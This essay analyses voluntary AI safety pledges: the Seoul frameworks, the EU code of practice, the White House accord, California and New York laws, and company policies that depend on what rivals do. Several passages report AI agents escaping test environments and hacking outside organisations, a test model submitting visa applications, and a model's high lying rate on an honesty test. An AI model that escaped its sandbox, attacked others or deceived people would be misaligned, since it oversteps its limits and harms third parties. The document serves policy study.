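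These companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and an outsider could check whether they had. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. When the UK government announced the agreement, it highlighted the strongest promise, that "in the extreme" companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

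The UK government text still leaves most important judgments to the companies. They set their own thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve" if the companies explain the changes publicly. The text also applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could argue that none of them are covered.

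### Who published a framework

METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and noted that IBM and Samsung had released similar documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, named six signatories that had published nothing. Together, the two lists account for all twenty companies:

| Position in December 2025 | Signed May 2024 | Joined February 2025 |
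|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a similar document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published neither | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Between 60% and 70% of signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework, depending on whether IBM and Samsung count, though some published late. Mistral and Z.ai had not published one by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. Two of the four companies that joined later published a framework, compared with ten of the original sixteen, but four companies are too few to show whether later joiners are less reliable.

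The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The six companies with no framework missed it, and xAI had released only a draft, so at most thirteen of the twenty signatories could have published a finished document on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least part of the promise unmet.

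The pledge may still have prompted some companies to act. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR added the other nine later. Anthropic's first framework dates from September 2023, so the promise to publish one required little new from the company.

### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that leaves out much of what it promised in Seoul. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies without capability thresholds have not necessarily broken the pledge, since the Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds, such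 as those based on estimates of risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of those six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, partly because of what competitors might do.

Stelling and colleagues at the French safety organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so difficulty alone can't explain the low scores.

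The frameworks are weakest in the parts outsiders would need to detect a breach. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Seoul signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but such vague terms make that hard.

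The three frameworks in METR's first comparison average 29% on SaferAI's scale, while the nine later ones average 16%. The Seoul pledge therefore seems to have led more companies to publish frameworks, but the new ones were less demanding. The scores rate the frameworks' wording rather than the companies' conduct. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

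The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades. The next table compares the experts' grades for safety frameworks with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous December and with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | SaferAI score | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
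|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F | F |

Among companies with no framework, signing made little difference to grades. In July 2026, Z.ai received the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, and Mistral received the same grade as DeepSeek. The institute reports that companies without frameworks, laggards in Lenox's terms, gained some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those signatures as "generic".

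Anthropic's grade rose even though it had dropped its framework's central commitment to pause unilaterally. One reviewer said this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed of the nine companies', and the reviewers rewarded that detail.

Some companies had also not finished implementing the frameworks they published. Two years after Seoul, the institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's listing relied on the company's own account.

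### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the publication asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the new Seoul agreements, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves".

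Later disputes have mostly concerned companies' own frameworks, which the Seoul signatories promised to follow. The Midas Project records alleged violations, and several of the cases below come from Gallagher's account for the project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and its finished framework appeared six months late, in August. In July it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds on cyber tests, and xAI left them out of the final version.

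The final version did set one clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher responds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. The limit may have influenced xAI by then, but one result so close to it is weak evidence of that.

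Google's case was about late documentation. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests before the launch.

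A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. Google may have done the necessary testing in time, but nobody outside the company could check.

OpenAI's dispute, also in February 2026, was over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself acting contrary to its developers' intentions, as well as against misuse by customers. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

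OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

Chayes and Chayes accept ambiguity as an excuse when a party has acted in good faith, but the excuse is weaker here than in a treaty. Many governments negotiate a treaty's wording and may leave it vague because they can't agree. OpenAI wrote its framework alone and could have stated the condition about independent action before it needed to rely on it. The difficulty of measuring the ability to act independently is a more serious defence, but a company that can't rule out a danger could apply the safeguards anyway.

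The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and its account of each case is disputed or incomplete. The cases differ in seriousness, since publishing a model card a week late matters less than releasing a model that failed the company's own test. But all three companies could interpret their own rules and release their models before anyone else had a say.

### What happened to companies that fell short

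Nobody has expelled a company from either pledge, and there is no public record of one leaving. The UK government page for the Seoul commitments lists only its publication in May 2024 and the addition of signatories in February 2025. The six companies without a framework in December 2025 were still signatories. The White House text has no procedure for removing a company.

The Seoul commitments set one deadline but named nobody to follow up with companies that missed it. By contrast, the American chemical distributors' association and the parties to the Montreal Protocol both pursued members that missed deadlines.

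Companies that fell short of their pledges have mainly faced bad publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause, and included their grades. Being named in the institute's reports has not led Mistral or Z.ai to publish a framework. Z.ai answered the institute's detailed survey in 2026, whereas xAI, which has a framework, did not. Keeping a company among the signatories may preserve some contact with it, but Z.ai's framework grade has not improved.

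Legislators have since made some of these promises enforceable. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This is encouraging for supporters of lenient pledges, because companies tried the practice voluntarily before a law built on it. Gallagher objects that the law lets companies write their own rules, and that $1 million is trivial for OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. She also cites the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set the right standards.

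Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the California law and kept its more detailed policy outside the law's scope. She proposes that a government-supervised expert body write the standards instead, as one does for American accounting rules.

The law can also apply to companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. Mistral has signed the EU code of practice, which requires it to give a safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework that the AI Office can read.

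## Two agreements with negotiated leniency: the EU code and the White House accord

No one was responsible for following up with companies that missed the Seoul deadline, so no one gave them permission to be late. Two later agreements were lenient by design. European officials promised to be patient for a year with companies that signed the EU's code of practice. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies accepted four broad duties and agreed two months later on dates for them.

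### How the EU code is tied to the law

The EU's AI Act is binding. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to very capable models. The Act leaves the methods open, so the Commission had thirteen independent experts write a code that fills them in, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code has three chapters:

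- Transparency: a company keeps a standard description of each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it.
- Copyright: a company adopts a copyright policy, collects only web content it can lawfully access and respects website owners' machine-readable refusals.
- Safety and security: this chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

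Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. For each model, it assesses four named dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It then sends the AI Office a report on the results. If a serious incident occurs, the company has between two and fifteen days to report it, depending on the harm. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

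Companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul pledge, but a public authority now reads their frameworks and can ask for changes.

A company that withdraws from the code is still bound by the Act unless it leaves the European market. Canada, by contrast, could avoid Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty. Companies can be fined only for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had sales of about $165 billion in 2024, the maximum would be almost $5 billion. The Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

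### What the drafters softened

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text in July. The clearest retreat was over which dangers every signatory must assess. The November draft included large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and the final text kept it off the list of named dangers. Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

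The copyright chapter shrank as well. Under the March draft, companies still had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the suppliers of third-party datasets had respected website owners' opt-outs. The final text omits this measure.

Large American companies had pressed for a lighter code. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called its requirements unworkable, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, objected to its copyright terms and to outside testing of models. The US government wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had special workshops with the drafters while other participants had far less access. Others wanted a stricter code. Copyright holders protested that the March draft gave away too much, and members of the European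 Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to making the assessment of discrimination risks optional.

The timing fits the view that lobbying softened the code, but it doesn't show which request led to which change. The drafters also had a legal reason to drop discrimination from the compulsory list, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and even a very simple model can discriminate. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted, because the code kept outside testing, though with exceptions.

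The number of signatures the changes gained is also hard to estimate. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign even the softened version.

### Who signed, and the year of grace

By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms, and no Chinese developer had signed. Kaplan said Meta refused because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

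xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright terms an overreach. For anyone mainly worried about catastrophic risk, this partial signature cost nothing, because xAI accepted the whole of the chapter that deals with such risk. If the Commission had offered the code as a single package, xAI might have stayed out over copyright, as Gilligan's argument for letting members accept different obligations would predict. Meta had the same choice of chapters and took none of them.

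The Commission promised that until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Only signatories received that promise, so it gave companies a reason to sign as well as time to adapt. The end date was known from the start, which made the arrangement safer than open-ended leniency. But the Commission set no intermediate targets like those Montreal's members gave Russia, and the code did not require signatories to publish how far behind they were. Outsiders therefore can't tell which companies used the year to catch up and which waited. Under a separate rule in the Act, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

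### The first test of enforcement

The first serious test of the EU code involves two companies that signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission replied that it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the answers.

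The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disputed whether the Act reaches that far, Constantin wrote in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

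If the lawyers are right, the code is stricter than the Act, because signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act would then have some merit, and a signatory could break its promise to assess risks during development without risking a fine.

OpenAI's breach also occurred before the enforcement powers began, while the Commission's promise to be patient still held. It would be odd to read that promise as covering an attack on an outside company. Signatories would learn from an investigation how far that patience extended.

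Meta, which refused to sign the code, also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment, but Bloomberg named only OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that not signing protects a company, because the incidents may differ in seriousness. The Commission can investigate Meta under the same Act.

### A one-page accord

The idea for the White House accord came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat together at a state dinner for the Chinese president in September 2026. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch for AI executives on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, attributes this account to Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed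 sources. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The result is formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI in general, and some writers call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

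1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
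4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or withhold a model that fails a test. There were no penalties and no timetable, so at first a company could have done nothing for a year without missing a deadline.

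The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

| Company | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed all chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed all chapters | Attended the lunch, did not sign |
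| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed |

Meta's record fits the coalition models, since it refused a demanding text and joined a vague one that it had reportedly written. Amazon and Microsoft accepted the much more detailed European code but did not join the accord. Strictness is an unlikely reason for their absence, since both had also been among the seven companies in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of 2023. The accord's informal origins may have mattered more, because lawyers have little time to approve a text that circulates shortly before a lunch.

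Of these eight companies, six had accepted at least the safety chapter of the EU code and six signed the accord. Easier terms changed which companies took part without increasing their number. The comparison is rough, because companies that don't sign the EU code are still subject to the Act, which gives them a reason to sign the code that they don't have for the accord.

### Dates without penalties

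On 3 December 2026, 65 days after the lunch, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

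By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, a reporter will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, which would have had no clear answer in October. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all five deadlines before anyone outside it had examined a single control. The wording for board committees is also weaker than the rest, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept its promise. Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding" when it reported the deadlines, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

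If all six companies report success in February, that will be weak evidence of safety, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about easy treaties. Setting up a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan costs companies of this size little money, and some of them had taken such steps before.

Government pressure, as well as the accord, produced the deadlines. In October, the task force's leaders, who include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, which Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described as a rare effort by this administration to exert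 more power over AI developers. A vice chair of the task force is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures.

Incidents and official pressure therefore probably explain much of the tightening. The accord may still have helped by giving the task force a list of duties to set dates for, and Clayton said the group's first meeting built on the accord. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. That is twelve days after the last deadline. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

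### Whether the start was worth having

Zuckerberg defended the agreement as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Two of the largest AI companies did not sign, but the rest of his argument has some support. A company that had refused Europe's safety chapter accepted outside auditors in principle. Deadlines were added about two months later, and none of the six signatories left in response. The American chemical industry, by contrast, took seven years to set a deadline for adopting the Responsible Care codes.

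Supporters also value flexibility. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

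Critics reply that companies which can choose their own auditor haven't given up much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publicise a favourable report. Two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications for auditors, but that interest doesn't affect whether her example is sound.

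Experience with environmental programmes supports part of each argument. Results under ISO 14001 suggest that a flexible standard can help if outsiders check compliance, so external auditors are the most promising part of the accord. But an AI auditor with a narrow brief could confirm only that a company has a plan, as some reviewers of chemical firms did in the 1990s. The EU code is more specific, requiring outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing and experience of testing models.

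The lack of penalties is a separate weakness, because even a perfect audit deters nobody if failing it has no consequences. Under the accord, an auditor reports to the company's own board, so a poor result brings bad publicity only if someone discloses it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

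An even looser text followed in December. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) announced the result on 4 December. The principles call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability but do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The foundation lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as contributors. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, counts ten principles and, citing the BBC, calls several of these companies signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which are absent from the White House accord, thus lent their names to a text that contains nothing an auditor could check.

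### From published frameworks to state law

Safety frameworks are the best case for starting with weak commitments, because they began as a voluntary practice and are now a legal duty in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply their framework rules to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

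| | Seoul pledge (2024) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sign | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a model if its risks can't be sufficiently reduced | Yes, "in the extreme" | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
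| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws are stricter than the pledge in some ways. A covered developer can't decline to take part, and it faces a fine if it breaks its own framework. But the laws are weaker on the most demanding promise the companies made in Seoul, which was to withhold a dangerous model. Neither law requires this unless the developer's own framework does. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before signing. California's law also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

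It is harder to show that the pledges caused these laws. SB 53 contains some evidence that voluntary practice mattered. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but reported too inconsistently to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. A company that already has a framework loses little when the law requires one, and it gains if the law binds a rival without one.

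The order of events suggests other causes as well, because legislators were trying to require written safety plans before most companies had promised to publish any. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul pledge, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it that August, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and outside checks. Wiener's SB 53 followed their approach.

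The Seoul pledge can't have supplied the original idea either, since Anthropic already had a framework. It most likely helped by spreading the practice. By the time SB 53 passed, companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had also published frameworks, which probably reduced the industry's resistance to a disclosure law. The spread of frameworks may also have made the law less demanding, because a bill that would have required substantially more of companies failed while one close to their existing practice passed.

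The White House accord seems less likely to follow the same path into law. In California and New York, legislators pressed for binding rules while companies experimented with voluntary ones. The accord's text allows that its steps may one day become law, but on the day he signed it, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. In December 2025, he had also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. If his administration used the accord to argue for overriding the state laws, voluntary promises without fines would replace legal duties enforced by modest fines.

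## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Besides signing joint pledges, developers write their own safety policies, and each must decide what to do if a rival takes fewer precautions. A company that promises to be careful whatever happens may lose customers to one that isn't. It can avoid that loss by promising to be careful only if others are, but then its promise is only as reliable as theirs.

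### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI described its current rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, needs them during development as well. OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case it would:

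- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- check that looser rules would not make severe harm significantly more likely overall
- keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. The clause's conditions partly answer the objection by barring OpenAI from loosening its rules in secret or merely because it expects a rival to be careless. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and none of them requires it to restore the old safeguards once the rival improves.

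The third condition is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents, because attackers can already use the rival's model, whereas each careless developer adds to the risk of an accident.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity.

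In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions do little for society unless all the relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This language is looser than OpenAI's and sets no comparable conditions. Google had moved to version 3.0 by December 2025, and the extracts METR quotes on its danger thresholds, which cover misuse, automated AI research and misaligned models, don't mention rivals.

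### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept that commitment but made the required tests less specific. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed one security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. For example, it said that frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests.

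The early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already took some account of other developers. Version 1.0 allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Competition became central in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It therefore gave up its firm promise in anticipation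 of the problem, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

Several of the new promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Whatever rivals do | Maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and commission a roughly annual outside check on its procedures |
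| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while its lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

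Anthropic's two promises to delay do not apply if the race is close and even one rival with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic could then go ahead on the grounds that its models add little to the danger others already pose. It would have to publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to persuade governments to act. If this argument played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report. These steps would expose the decision to criticism, but Anthropic could still go ahead.

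Anthropic revised the policy four more times between 2 April and 8 July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current.

Gallagher quotes two further explanations for the February change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding those abilities would have forced a costly slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His point is still a serious argument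 against one company making strict promises, since a developer that would lose heavily from a bad test result has a reason not to look for one.

Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, so she wants rules for all AI companies. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their own safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost.

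### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. Each careful developer makes the world safer, which is worth 4 units to each of the three developers. A careful developer loses 3 units from delays, plus 3 units of business to each rival that races.

| Careful developers | Each careful developer receives | Each racing developer receives |
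|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | – |

A developer that is careful while both rivals race gets −5, compared with 0 if everyone races. If it promises to be careful only after both rivals are, it risks nothing by promising first.

The condition also gives the last developer a reason to join. If the other two are careful whatever it does, it gets 14 by racing and only 9 by joining. If they are careful only when it is, racing leaves all three with 0, so it does better by joining.

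But suppose the third developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and races regardless. Both conditional promises lapse and nobody is careful, although the other two would have received 2 each by staying careful anyway. They could instead promise to be careful as long as at least one other developer is. Their agreement would then survive the holdout, but a third developer that cared only about its payoff would no longer have a reason to join.

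The choice between the two conditions depends on how likely the third developer is to join. Requiring everyone produces three careful developers if the third joins and none if it doesn't, while requiring one other produces two. The first two developers get a higher average payoff from requiring everyone if the chance that the third will join is above 22% (2 ÷ 9). But requiring everyone produces more careful developers on average only if that chance is above 67%. Between 22% and 67%, the companies have a reason to choose the condition that leaves the public less safe.

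Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals resembles the condition that requires every company to take part, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. OpenAI's clause can also respond to a single rival, but it limits how far the safeguards may fall. Suppose two companies have full safeguards, worth 10 units each, and a third, the holdout, has safeguards worth 2. If the first two lower theirs to 3 each, just above the holdout's, total protection falls from 22 to 8. Drafters could reduce this loss by letting companies relax only the safeguards that the holdout has made ineffective, and by having them restore those safeguards when the holdout improves.

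To apply any conditional promise, a company also has to know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. If developers behave like the conditional cooperators in laboratory games, a false report that one of them has cut corners could lead the others to cut corners too.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to make rivals' conduct easier to see. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

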